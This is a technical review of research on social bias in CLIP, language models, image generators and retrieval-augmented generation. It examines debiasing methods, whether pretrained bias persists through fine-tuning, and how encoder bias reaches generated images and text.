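Researchers still disagree about what counts as successful debiasing. In *IsoAct*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) judge it by how poorly a classifier can recover the attribute, and use retrieval only to check that the embeddings remain useful. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this criterion is a poor predictor of skew in search results. The criterion is more relevant if a developer will train another system on the embeddings, since that system could learn to use any remaining information about the attribute.

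The reply also applies only to the queries researchers have tested. Berg and colleagues' tokens roughly halved skew for adjectives but barely changed it for occupations, so a search engine could pass one test and still return skewed results for many ordinary searches.

### Balancing the results directly

A system can also return balanced results without correcting its embeddings. Lazzaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Ali and colleagues that replaced a neutral query with one for each group, such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", and merged the results. This beat several of the more sophisticated methods. The method depends on the model's ability to tell men from women, which debiasing often tries to remove.

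*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates the balancing. For each query that seems sensitive to group membership, the system briefly retrains the text encoder to favor underrepresented groups among the top 1,024 images, then resets it before the next query. It identifies the groups by comparing images with average embeddings from a labeled set of faces.

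They took the labels from close-up faces in UTKFace and tested the new system on FACET, a collection of photographs that show people's whole bodies. Gender skew fell from 0.478 to 0.053, while three earlier methods, including CLIP-clip and projection, reduced it only to about 0.46. If the score treats equal shares as fair, part of the original skew may come from the mix of people in FACET, which correcting the embeddings would not change. The new system also has an advantage because it trains on almost the same set of top images used to calculate MaxSkew@1000.

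Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 68.3 to 70.4 percent, though this may be because the system takes guidance from a larger CLIP model. Age skew on FACET barely changed, going from 0.744 to 0.742.

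## Does further training keep or erase the pretrained bias?

Bias carries over most clearly when a search system uses CLIP unmodified. Many products adapt a pretrained model first, which may remove the bias. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining persist through later training and cause harm in the finished system. In a weaker version, the pretrained model mostly determines those harms.

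Developers adapt models in three main ways. Prompting changes the instructions but not the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Connector training trains a small added network that links two existing models, such as an image encoder and a language model. Fine-tuning continues training the model's own weights on data for the task. The results only partly support the expectation that pretrained bias fades as more of the model changes.

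### Prompting

*Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B and 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B on the 3,160 sentences of WinoBias, each of which contains two occupations and a pronoun. The pronoun can refer to either occupation in half of the sentences, and can sensibly refer to only one in the rest.

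The same team later extended this study in *Bias after Prompting*, using the same method. The team scored how far each occupation leaned male or female in a model's plain continuations, and again when a multiple-choice prompt offered both occupations and "Unknown". The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

Mackraz and colleagues also tried to raise and lower the bias through prompts. With a neutral prompt and no examples, Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 27.79 percent. Asking the model to promote gender equality lowered this to 25.83 percent, and asking it to embrace misogyny raised it to 32.79 percent. Across all the models, the correlation with the original bias never fell below 0.92.

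The neutral prompt's effect on Llama 3 8B depended on the kind of sentence, which the averages don't show. When only one answer was right, the prompt cut bias from 27.73 to 7.30 percent. When either answer was possible, bias rose from 46.01 to 48.69 percent. A clear question seems to help the model use the meaning of the sentence, but the model still relies on the stereotype when the sentence doesn't determine the answer.

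These correlations are high partly because both scores use the same sentences and the same formula. A developer also can't use them to choose a model, because Falcon was less biased than Llama 3 8B when continuing text (29.46 against 36.87 percent) but slightly more biased when prompted (28.23 against 27.79 percent).

All four models had already been instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned to follow requests, so *Bias after Prompting* compares Mistral and Falcon with their earlier versions. Instruction tuning left the pattern of bias across occupations almost intact, with the scores before and after correlating at 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. It reduced the average bias somewhat, from 40.87 to 34.06 percent in Mistral but only from 30.93 to 29.46 percent in Falcon.

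The correlation between original and prompted bias is weaker for some groups than for others. On a question-answering test, it was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion, and 0.42 for nationality.

Some prompts weakened the link. One method replaces the terms in a question with neutral placeholders before asking the original question. It cut Llama 3 8B's bias to 5.67 percent and the correlation to 0.69, but the correlation stayed above 0.9 in Mistral and Falcon. Another method tells the model the opposite of the stereotype, for example that most drummers are women. In Llama 3 8B, this produced a correlation of −0.47, so occupations that had leaned male tended to lean female. Bias still fell to 9.33 percent because the reversed leanings were smaller than the originals.

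*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) provides more direct evidence on instruction tuning. The researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping fits, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028.

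Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. Stereotyping was also only one of the 32 biases. Other faults may have a different origin. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never follow misleading cues in a prompt, and that the tendency to follow them appears mainly with fine-tuning.

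### A connector between CLIP and a language model

Ramos and colleagues ran the most direct test of the hypothesis for CLIP. They started with 29 CLIP models that differ in architecture, amount of training data and length of training. They chose ten of these with similar general accuracy (60 to 65 percent) but different levels of bias, so that differences in accuracy would not obscure the effect of bias.

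Each of the ten systems connects a CLIP model to the same language model, Phi-3, through a small two-layer network that converts image embeddings into a form the language model can use. Training changed only this connector's weights and left CLIP and Phi-3 frozen. The connector was trained first on 558,000 captioned images and then on questions and instructions about images. All ten systems used the same data and settings.

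Before this training, the researchers measured each CLIP model's gaps in recall@5 between groups, using everyday photographs, and its MaxSkew@1000 on FairFace.

Afterward, they tested how well each system captioned images and answered questions about them. They again measured accuracy gaps between groups, and they used two measures of unwanted association. For the first, they checked whether the system's answers were more closely tied to a person's group than the correct answers were. For the second, they trained a classifier to guess the person's group from a caption, and compared how well it did on the system's captions and on human-written ones.

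Combining the measures, tasks and attributes gave 28 correlations across the ten models. The strongest was between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the finished system (Spearman's ρ = 0.61, p = 0.06). Most of the others were weak, and no measure or attribute gave consistently strong correlations.

Ramos and colleagues also checked whether the gaps favored the same group in the CLIP model and the finished system. When a CLIP model retrieved captions more accurately for lighter-skinned people than for darker-skinned people, the finished system did not reliably answer questions more accurately for lighter-skinned people. The same was true of gender and captioning.

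With ten models, a correlation (ρ) must exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Even if the true correlation were 0.6, an experiment of this size would miss it more than half the time. A single significant result would not have meant much, since 28 independent tests would produce one or two by chance. The study is good evidence against a very strong and general link between CLIP's bias score and bias in the finished system, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

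### CLIP's bias depends on the photographs

The weak correlations may also reflect unstable bias scores. Ramos and colleagues sorted the photographs in one collection, PHASE, by how the 29 CLIP models embedded them, and found five groups that the models largely agreed on. They then ranked the models by bias within each group and compared these rankings with the one for the whole collection.

| Photographs | Gender bias: ρ with whole collection | Skin-tone bias: ρ with whole collection |
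|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | Not available |

Only the correlations for watermarked photographs are statistically significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole collection had the highest bias on photographs with guitars.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because a group could have as few as 100 photographs. If half showed men and half showed women, and the true recall was 80 percent for both, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 8 points. A developer who uses one set of photographs to pick the "least biased" CLIP model may therefore pick a different model with another set.

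### Do the finished systems converge?

Ramos and colleagues explain their results by the connectors converging during training. Because Phi-3 is frozen, every connector has to convert its CLIP model's embeddings into something the same language model can use. With enough training on the same data, the ten connectors end up giving Phi-3 much the same input. The finished systems then have similar biases, and the remaining differences are mostly due to chance.

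To test this, they calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of images in PHASE for each model. They then compared the models' lists of scores, again by cosine similarity, since the lists should match if the models represent the same images as similar. They did the same for the connectors' output. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after it, and the standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003.

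This is consistent with convergence, but the measure is weak, because two lists of positive numbers can have a cosine near 1 even when they rank items differently. Suppose one model gives three pairs of images similarities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.92, and another gives them 0.95, 0.90 and 0.93. The models rank the pairs in opposite order, yet the cosine between their lists is 0.999. If the connectors place all images closer together, the score will rise whether or not the models agree more about which images are alike. A correlation between the lists would be a better test because it ignores their overall level.

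Ramos and colleagues conclude that pretraining bias becomes "largely irrelevant to downstream bias", but this goes further than their evidence. Comparing models can reveal only the effect of differences between them. If all ten CLIP models associate women with kitchens to the same degree, all ten finished systems could inherit the association, and a comparison across them would still show no correlation. Convergence means only that the systems have similar levels of bias, which could be high or low.

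### Fine-tuning on biased text

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa for two tasks. The first was to read an online biography with the pronouns removed and predict which of 28 occupations the person has. The second was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, a task in which systems often flag harmless comments that mention groups such as gay people.

For the first task, they measured pretrained bias by how strongly RoBERTa preferred "she" or "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". For the second, they had it complete sentences about a group and scored how negative the added words were. They then altered the model in several ways before fine-tuning it:

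- **No pretraining.** They started from random weights, which removes everything the model had learned.
- **Noise.** They added random numbers to the word embeddings.
- **Debiasing.** They projected a bias direction out of the embeddings, in varying strengths.

These changes greatly altered the pretrained bias but had little effect on bias in the finished systems. The debiased model was still 1.3 times more likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography had used "he" than one whose biography had used "she". Even the model with no pretraining developed much the same gender gaps across occupations. For toxicity, skipping pretraining or adding noise modestly reduced the typical bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink.

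Steed and colleagues did find a correlation between pretrained bias and task bias in the unaltered model, of 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across the terms for groups. They suspected that a third factor lay behind it, because the web text used for pretraining and the biographies used for fine-tuning come from the same culture. For occupations, they tested this with a regression of the form

$$\log(\text{task bias}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,(\text{pretrained bias}) + \beta_2\,(\text{share of women}) + \text{controls}$$

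where the share of women is the proportion of biographies in that occupation that use "she". The coefficient β₁ shows how much pretrained bias matters among occupations with the same share of women.

For a given occupation, a 10 percent increase in the share of women was associated with a 6.5 percent increase in the rate at which the system recognized women in that occupation, relative to men. A change in pretrained bias as large as the one debiasing had produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent in that rate.

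Pretrained bias mattered more for toxicity. A one-standard-deviation rise in negative sentiment toward a group was associated with 3.7 percent more false alarms. A 10 percent increase in the share of toxic comments among those mentioning the group was associated with 6.3 percent more false alarms. The effects are hard to compare because their units differ, but the first is not negligible.

The version with random weights is the strongest evidence here that biased fine-tuning data are enough to produce a biased system, because it had no pretrained stereotypes to pass on. Pretrained bias could still have an effect when it is present.

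Another experiment by Steed and colleagues suggests that pretraining can affect a model's bias after fine-tuning. They deleted every comment mentioning the listed groups from the toxicity data used for fine-tuning. The pretrained model, RoBERTa, still kept its original pattern of bias (the correlation with the original was 0.93), while a model with no pretraining lost it (0.09). RoBERTa had probably learned from the web that people often use "gay" as an insult, and nothing in the fine-tuning data corrected this.

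When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of women and men in each occupation in the data, the pattern of bias stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. Orgad and colleagues did reduce bias by using balanced biographies. The two results may not conflict, since the gender gaps could have shrunk while their pattern stayed the same.

### Corrections that survive fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about correcting a model in advance. They also used RoBERTa, but they fine-tuned it twice:

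1. They trained it on a first task and corrected its bias at the same time. One method penalizes the model for relying on listed words, such as the names of groups. Another trains it against an adversary that tries to detect, for instance, the writer's dialect.
2. They discarded the final layer, which produces the predictions, and kept the rest.
3. They fine-tuned the result on a second task with no correction.

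Several of the experiments concern hate speech on Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The table shows how much false alarms varied between groups on a separate set of test sentences. Lower scores are fairer.

| First task → second task | Second task only | Both tasks, no correction | Both tasks, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab → other half | 21.50 | 17.67 | 10.02 |
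| Stormfront → Gab | 20.01 | 14.00 | 12.23 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.51 | 8.26 | 6.86 |

Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the correction, because both include the extra training. That effect clearly persisted when both tasks used the same kind of data. When the data differed, most of the improvement came from the extra training itself, and the further gain from the correction was no larger than the variation between runs. A second test, on harmless newspaper sentences that mention a group, gives firmer support. The Gab-to-Stormfront system was right 77.0 percent of the time without the correction and 81.2 percent with it, and repeated runs varied by only about a point.

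The results were worse when the tasks differed. Jin and colleagues trained the model first to predict occupations and then to resolve pronouns. The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and other sentences was 8.04 points after pronoun training alone, 10.54 after both tasks, and 9.27 after both with the correction. Training on occupations first therefore increased the bias, and the correction removed only about half of the increase.

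Bias increased in two of three cases when Jin and colleagues froze the encoder, even though this kept the second round of training from altering the corrected encoder. For example, the Gab-to-Stormfront system with a frozen encoder was right on only 64.6 percent of the newspaper sentences. They suggest that a frozen encoder has less capacity to learn the new task, so the system relies on crude signals such as the name of a group.

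They also examined why the correction persists. After the first stage, the model gave little weight to group names, and small changes to the model would barely affect that weight because its gradient was also small. The second round of training therefore had little immediate tendency to restore the model's reliance on those names.

Steed and colleagues removed a direction from the word embeddings, which may leave enough related information for fine-tuning to rebuild the bias. Jin and colleagues trained the whole encoder to perform a task without relying on group names, and the benefits were clearest in later tasks of the same kind. Steed and colleagues consider the two sets of results compatible because Jin and colleagues' correction was itself a form of fine-tuning.

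### Fine-tuning models that handle images

Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, asked whether the effects of extra gender-neutral pretraining would carry over to later tasks. They trained three families of models that process images and text (LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP) for one more pass over captions, gradually replacing words such as "woman" with words such as "person". They then fine-tuned both the original and the gender-neutral versions to answer questions, compare pictures with descriptions, and retrieve images and captions.

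One study measured intrinsic bias in LXMERT and ALBEF by hiding the gendered words in captions and having the models guess them. It then checked whether the guesses linked gender to objects more strongly than the data did. Gender-neutral training brought LXMERT closer to the level of bias in the data, but after fine-tuning, the neutral versions were not consistently less biased. On one set of questions, neutral training reduced bias amplification in a version of ALBEF but increased it in BLIP.

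Retrieval gave a similar result. For captions that did not mention gender, every fine-tuned model returned about twice as many images of men as of women, whatever its intrinsic bias. But the validation set had 345 images labeled as male and 207 labeled as female, so a system that ignored gender would return about 1.7 times as many images of men. This weakens the result as evidence of a persistent bias.

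Neutral training narrowed the accuracy gaps between groups for most models on retrieval and one set of questions. For one version of LXMERT, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy fell by 4.5 points. A correction can therefore make a system's accuracy more equal across groups without reducing its tendency to link gender with particular answers. Most of these results come from a single training run, and scores often vary between runs.

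Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, asked how much fine-tuning data it takes to replace a pretrained bias. To create a biased image model, they trained it to classify people in photographs as men or women. For comparison, they trained other models to recognize hats, bangs or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each model to recognize 11 other features, such as earrings and bags under the eyes. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rates between women and men.

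With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the gendered model led to more bias than the comparison models for four of the 11 features. Pretrained bias was more likely to persist when the feature was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when the feature was harder to see than gender. For example, if bags under the eyes are hard to spot and most people shown with them are men, a model that already recognizes men can easily use gender to predict them instead.

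More data removed the difference. The gendered model was no more biased than the comparison model after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

A better mix of images could also reduce bias without a larger dataset. In one experiment, women made up 20 percent of the fine-tuning images that showed bags under the eyes. Raising this to 30 percent cut the gap in false positives from 46 to 27 points, and the model's accuracy score stayed at 0.88. At 40 percent, the gap was 5 points, but the score fell to 0.85. Unlike Steed and colleagues, Wang and Russakovsky found that simple rebalancing works on a pretrained model.

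These image counts come from experiments on one relatively small type of image model, ResNet50, and on features visible in a photograph, so they are not a general rule. Wang and Russakovsky warn that stereotypical representations may transfer differently. For example, a web-trained model's association between a group and crime might appear in many more forms than a link between gender and earrings.

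### Why the studies disagree

The share of a model's weights that further training changes does not explain well whether pretrained bias persists. Instruction tuning changes a language model's weights, yet it preserved the ranking of occupations almost perfectly. Ramos and colleagues left all of CLIP's weights unchanged and found no consistent link.

Whether a pretrained bias persists seems to depend more on how much information the new data contain about the association in question. Hundreds of thousands of biographies contain a lot of information about gender and occupations, so training on them can replace what a model learned earlier. Instruction data probably contain much less. When Steed and colleagues deleted all mentions of a group from the new data, the pretrained bias remained. The face experiments also fit this account, since a few hundred images were too few to overwrite some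 biases and a few thousand were enough.

Some of the conflict is only apparent, because Ramos and colleagues compare whole models while Mackraz and colleagues compare occupations within one model. Steed and colleagues also compared occupations within one model, but they found a correlation of 0.43, whereas Mackraz and colleagues found 0.94 or more. Steed and colleagues had fine-tuned their model on biographies. They also used different tests for pretrained and task bias, while Mackraz and colleagues used the same sentences for both. Either difference could have lowered the correlation, and the two studies can't be used to separate their effects.

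Researchers could test this more clearly by fine-tuning two copies of the same model, one on a dataset with many examples of a group and the other on a dataset with none, then measuring task bias in both with the same independent test. Until someone does this for CLIP, developers have the most reason to worry about pretrained bias when they have little fine-tuning data, or when the people the system will affect rarely appear in that data.

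## Does the bias reach generated images and text?

Unlike a search system, a generator uses a second model to make new images or text, and that model has its own biases. Generators use encoders in two main ways. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion uses a text encoder to turn the user's prompt into an embedding that guides the image. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an encoder selects the documents that a language model receives before it answers.

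Stable Diffusion makes a picture in three steps:

1. A text encoder, usually CLIP's, embeds a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor".
2. A denoising network starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, using the text embedding as a guide at every step.
3. A decoder turns the result into a picture.

If the embedding of "doctor" lies closer to pictures of men than to pictures of women, the denoising network may draw men more often. It might also do so when the embedding is neutral, because it learned from its own huge set of captioned pictures. Much of the research is about separating these two sources of bias.

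### Tracing gender bias to the training data

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, started from the data. LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the web, and developers have trained several CLIP models on it. It doesn't record who appears in the pictures, so the team labeled them automatically:

1. A detector found about 277 million people. The team dropped those too small to judge, which left 200 million people in 108 million images.
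2. Three models that read both images and text labeled a sample of 3 million people as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team kept 100,000 examples, nearly all with unanimous labels.
3. They trained a classifier on these examples and ran it on all 200 million people. It was right 97.2 percent of the time on examples held back from training, and 90 to 95 percent of the time on two other photo collections.

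A second classifier labeled perceived race or ethnicity using seven categories. Across 648 images, it agreed with human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other (Cohen's κ of 0.64 and 0.65, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). These labels describe how people look to others, which may differ from how they identify.

The classifier labeled 42 percent of the people as men and 35 percent as women. Men appeared with crime-related words 57 percent more often than expected from their share of the collection. People perceived as Black appeared with such words 51 percent more often than expected, and people perceived as Middle Eastern about three times as often as expected.

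To relate the data to the models, Girrbach and colleagues used thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", leaving out words that appeared fewer than 100 times. For each word, they considered the images whose captions contain it and that show only women or only men. The word's data bias is the share of these images that show women.

They measured bias in CLIP with the SC-EAT formula, using the word as the item under test and photographs of women and men as the two attribute sets. To measure bias in Stable Diffusion, they generated 100 images for each of 3,710 words with each of two versions of the model (742,000 images in all), using prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". They kept images that showed one person of clear gender, generated more where needed, and calculated the share that showed women.

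R² for CLIP was 0.57 and 0.64 with photographs from two outside collections, and 0.71 with photographs from LAION-400M itself. R² for the two versions of Stable Diffusion was 0.64 and 0.63. The Stable Diffusion results don't have the shared-cosine problem that affects the retrieval studies, because both scores are counts of people in pictures.

Girrbach and colleagues summarize this as the data linearly predicting 60 to 70 percent of gender bias in the models. That percentage is R², the share of the variation between words that the best straight line accounts for. With an R² of 0.64, prediction errors are typically still 60 percent as large as those from guessing the average for every word.

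Like ρ, R² doesn't show how large a model's bias is. Suppose women appear in 30, 50 and 70 percent of the training images for three words, and in 10, 50 and 90 percent of the generated images. R² is 1, even though the generator doubled each word's distance from an equal split.

Some of the unexplained variation may come from indirect links. A word that rarely appears with pictures of women could still gain a female association from other words that often appear beside it. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three points. The training procedure may also matter, but testing that would require training CLIP from scratch. Chance adds some variation as well, since a share estimated from 100 images has a standard error of up to 5 points.

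The tests for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the chosen words with people who were not White. White people made up about 28 percent of those detected, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, and the classifier marked the race of more than half as unclear. A word that appears a few hundred times may therefore appear with only a handful of Southeast Asian or Latino people.

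The study links the data to CLIP and to Stable Diffusion separately, so it doesn't show that bias passes from an encoder into a generator. The CLIP models it scored also aren't the ones inside these generators, whose text encoder was trained on unpublished OpenAI data. If CLIP and Stable Diffusion each correlate at 0.80 with the same data, they would correlate with each other at 0.64 even if the data were their only connection. Steed and colleagues faced the same shared-cause problem in their work on text.

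The generators also learned from parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, which Girrbach and colleagues assume is similar. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) gives this assumption some support, since White people and men were again overrepresented in its sample of about 80,000 faces. However, one tool labeled 57 to 61 percent of the faces as male and another labeled more than 70 percent as male, so automatic labels can be quite inaccurate even when they agree on the direction of the bias.

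### Do image generators amplify the bias in their data?

Several studies have found that image generators exaggerate imbalances in their training images, such as the low share of women among engineers. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) argues that much of the apparent exaggeration comes from an unfair comparison.

They generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations and each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with training images whose captions named the occupation. With G as the percentage of women in the generated images and T as the percentage in the training images, amplification is

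$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Women appear in 25 percent of the training images for "engineer" but in only 10 percent of the generated ones. Those shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so the amplification is 15 points. Across all occupations and prompts, amplification averaged 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

However, about 60 percent of the captions state the person's gender, whereas the prompts never do. People are also more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions state gender for 68 percent of the images of female mechanics, compared with 30 percent of those of male mechanics. Among engineers, women appear in 40 percent of the images whose captions state gender and in only 10 percent of the rest. The prompt doesn't state gender either, and women appear in exactly 10 percent of the engineer images generated from it.

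Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions and prompts that were more alike.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, for captions that don't state gender | 2.05 |

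The 0.68 figure understates amplification because more than half of those prompts specified a gender, and the generator drew that gender 98 percent of the time. The 2.05 figure better estimates how much bias the generator adds when the prompt doesn't specify one. The unexplained gap was larger for some prompts. With "A portrait photo of", amplification was still 8.72 points after both restrictions.

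This is good evidence that Stable Diffusion mostly reproduces the patterns in its data. But it does little to help users, who seldom write prompts like the captions in the training data. Someone who types "a photo of an engineer" will still get a woman only about one time in ten.

Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show how much the text encoder contributes to the bias, and note that the encoder's training data are not public. They also used CLIP to classify the gender of the people in the images, so a bias in CLIP could affect the measurement as well as the images.

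Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *Generated Bias*, tried to separate gender bias in the text embeddings from bias added by the image-making stage in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2. They scored each word's association with gender using text embeddings alone, then scored the generated images against pictures of men and women, and attributed the difference to the image-making stage. They conclude that this stage adds bias.

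The evidence for this is weak. The measure of the difference between the stages ignores its sign, so it would be positive even if the second stage had reduced the bias. Cosines between two texts and cosines between two images may also differ in typical size, which would make the difference hard to interpret. A second measure divides the association between text and images by the association in text alone, so it becomes very large when the text shows almost no bias. For gymnastics it reached 26, although the difference between the stages was only 0.05.

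### Changing only the text encoder

A more direct test is to change only the generator's text encoder and see whether the pictures change, as *LightFair* (2025) does with Stable Diffusion.

The researchers measured how far the embedding of each of 80 occupations was from typical embeddings of male and female images. The more unequal the two distances were, the more unequal the numbers of men and women were among 500 generated images. The researchers then fine-tuned the text encoder to make an occupation's embedding equally distant from the images of each group, while keeping it close to the images of that occupation overall. They did not change the denoising network's weights.

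The table shows a bias score for the generated images, on which 0 means that every group appears equally often.

| Generator | Gender, before | Gender, after | Race, before | Race, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

These are large improvements, and the pictures also matched their prompts slightly better, as measured by CLIP. The correction worked less well on prompts closer to what people type. On 30 occupation prompts from a web collection, gender bias in version 1.5 fell only from 0.61 to 0.48, and the scores varied widely.

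The timing of the correction also matters. The network sets the general layout in the early steps, and features that indicate gender, such as hair and facial details, appear later. The researchers therefore use the original encoder for the first quarter of the steps and the corrected one for the rest. If they switch much later, the person's apparent gender is already fixed and the correction has almost no effect.

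*LightFair* is the best evidence here that a text encoder affects who appears in generated pictures, but it doesn't establish that the encoder was the original source of the imbalance. If the denoising network tends to draw male doctors regardless of the embedding, a new embedding that pushes toward women could cancel that tendency. *LightFair* also reports that the denoising network amplifies the encoder's bias, although it too compares distances between texts with distances between images.

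*DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026) also attributes skewed images to the text embeddings and the generator's unbalanced training data. It corrects the embeddings' influence inside the denoising network, at the layers where text guides the image. This reduces bias in the generated images without further training.

### When a language model interprets the prompt

Many newer image generators have replaced CLIP's text encoder with a large language model, which handles long and detailed prompts better. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four such generators, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, with four that use older text encoders. Each generator produced ten images for each of 1,024 prompts. On average, the images from the generators with language models were more skewed, at every level of prompt detail.

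The two sets of generators also differ in size, design and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the text encoder's effect. A second experiment is more informative because it changes only the system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell the language model how to interpret the user's words. When Park and colleagues removed these instructions, the text embeddings for neutral prompts had weaker associations with gender, and the generated images were less biased. Instructions that developers wrote to improve image quality can therefore add bias before image generation begins.

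They also converted the embeddings back into words. For neutral prompts about occupations, the recovered text often included a gender or another personal characteristic that the user had not mentioned. These details matched the people in the generated images 64 percent of the time. Without a baseline, that rate is not strong evidence of propagation. If the text and the images each indicated a man 75 percent of the time, independently of each other, they would still agree about gender 62.5 percent of the time.

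Specifying one characteristic can increase the skew in others. The prompt "a female civil engineer", for instance, often produced images of White women with blonde hair. To reduce such defaults, Park and colleagues have the language model write new instructions for each prompt. These instructions identify likely stereotypes and ask for variety in whatever the user left open. This lowered bias at every level of detail and barely changed scores on a standard test of image accuracy, where Qwen-Image fell from 0.877 to 0.874.

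### Controlling which document a language model reads

In RAG, biased output can also come from two sources. An encoder that favors documents about men may lead a language model to name men, but the language model may favor men even without those documents. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) measured the bias of the encoder and the language model separately.

They wrote questions with many correct answers, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?", and political questions with a liberal and a conservative answer to choose from. For gender, their bias score is the share of answers about women minus the share about men, so it runs from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women). For politics, −1 is fully liberal and 1 fully conservative. They apply the same score to the documents that the encoder retrieves, and model the answers as

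$$R = sE + L + \varepsilon$$

Here R is the bias of the system's answers, E is the bias of the retrieved documents, and L is the bias of the language model when it answers without a document. The sensitivity s measures how closely the answers follow the documents, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The last term, ε, covers everything else, such as irrelevant documents.

If s is 0.8, L is −0.4 and ε is 0, the answers have a bias of −0.4 even when the retrieved documents are balanced. For that bias to be 0, E has to be 0.5, so the retrieved documents must be biased in the opposite direction.

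Researchers fine-tuned 120 versions of a small encoder, half to favor documents about women and half to favor conservative documents, to varying degrees. They connected 20 versions for each topic to six language models and retrieved one document per question. The bias of the answers changed roughly linearly with the bias of the documents.

On gender, Llama 405B had a bias of −0.57 alone and −0.64 with the original encoder. Its answers were balanced when the documents had a bias of 0.32, meaning roughly two thirds of them were about women, if each concerned only one gender. An encoder with 109 million parameters could thus offset the bias of a language model with 405 billion. The encoder's retrieval quality barely changed, with a standard score of 0.526 before fine-tuning and 0.528 after. Altering queries by projection instead lowered the score to 0.419.

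The right amount of counter-bias depends on the language model. For political questions, it was 0.53 for Mistral, 0.04 for Llama 405B and −0.22 for Gemma 27B. An encoder tuned for one model could therefore make another's answers more biased, so developers would have to test each combination of encoder and language model. Qwen 2 7B's answers on politics depended so little on the documents that no version of the encoder could balance them.

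The results also look more complicated than the formula. Llama 405B alone had a political bias of −0.81, yet documents with a bias of just 0.04 were enough to balance it. Without ε, that would require a sensitivity of about 20, when the maximum is supposed to be 1, so ε must be large here. One possible reason is that the political prompt included an instruction to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT" only when the model received a document. Some of the apparent bias transfer may therefore come from the model following that instruction.

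E measures bias in the documents that the encoder retrieved, not intrinsic bias in the sense used for CLIP. The experiment therefore shows that bias in retrieval results carries into generated text, but not that bias in the embeddings carries into the retrieval results.

### Several documents at once

Practical systems usually retrieve several documents. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the experiment to two, three and five. They didn't retrain the encoder. Instead, they divided the documents by group and controlled how often each group filled each position in the list. Their formula gives every position its own weight:

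$$R = w_1E_1 + w_2E_2 + \dots + w_kE_k + b$$

If the weights for two documents are 0.5 and 0.3 and b is −0.1, placing a document about a woman first and one about a man second gives 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.1. In the opposite order, the result is −0.3. Reordering the same documents can therefore change the bias.

The formula predicted the results of unseen arrangements well for political questions, with R² between 0.899 and 0.987. For gender questions, R² was at least 0.987 with two documents but fell to 0.398 for Gemma with five. Gemma often refused to answer the gender questions, which may explain the poor fit. As the number of documents grew, each position had less influence, and some weights were negative in the five-document gender tests.

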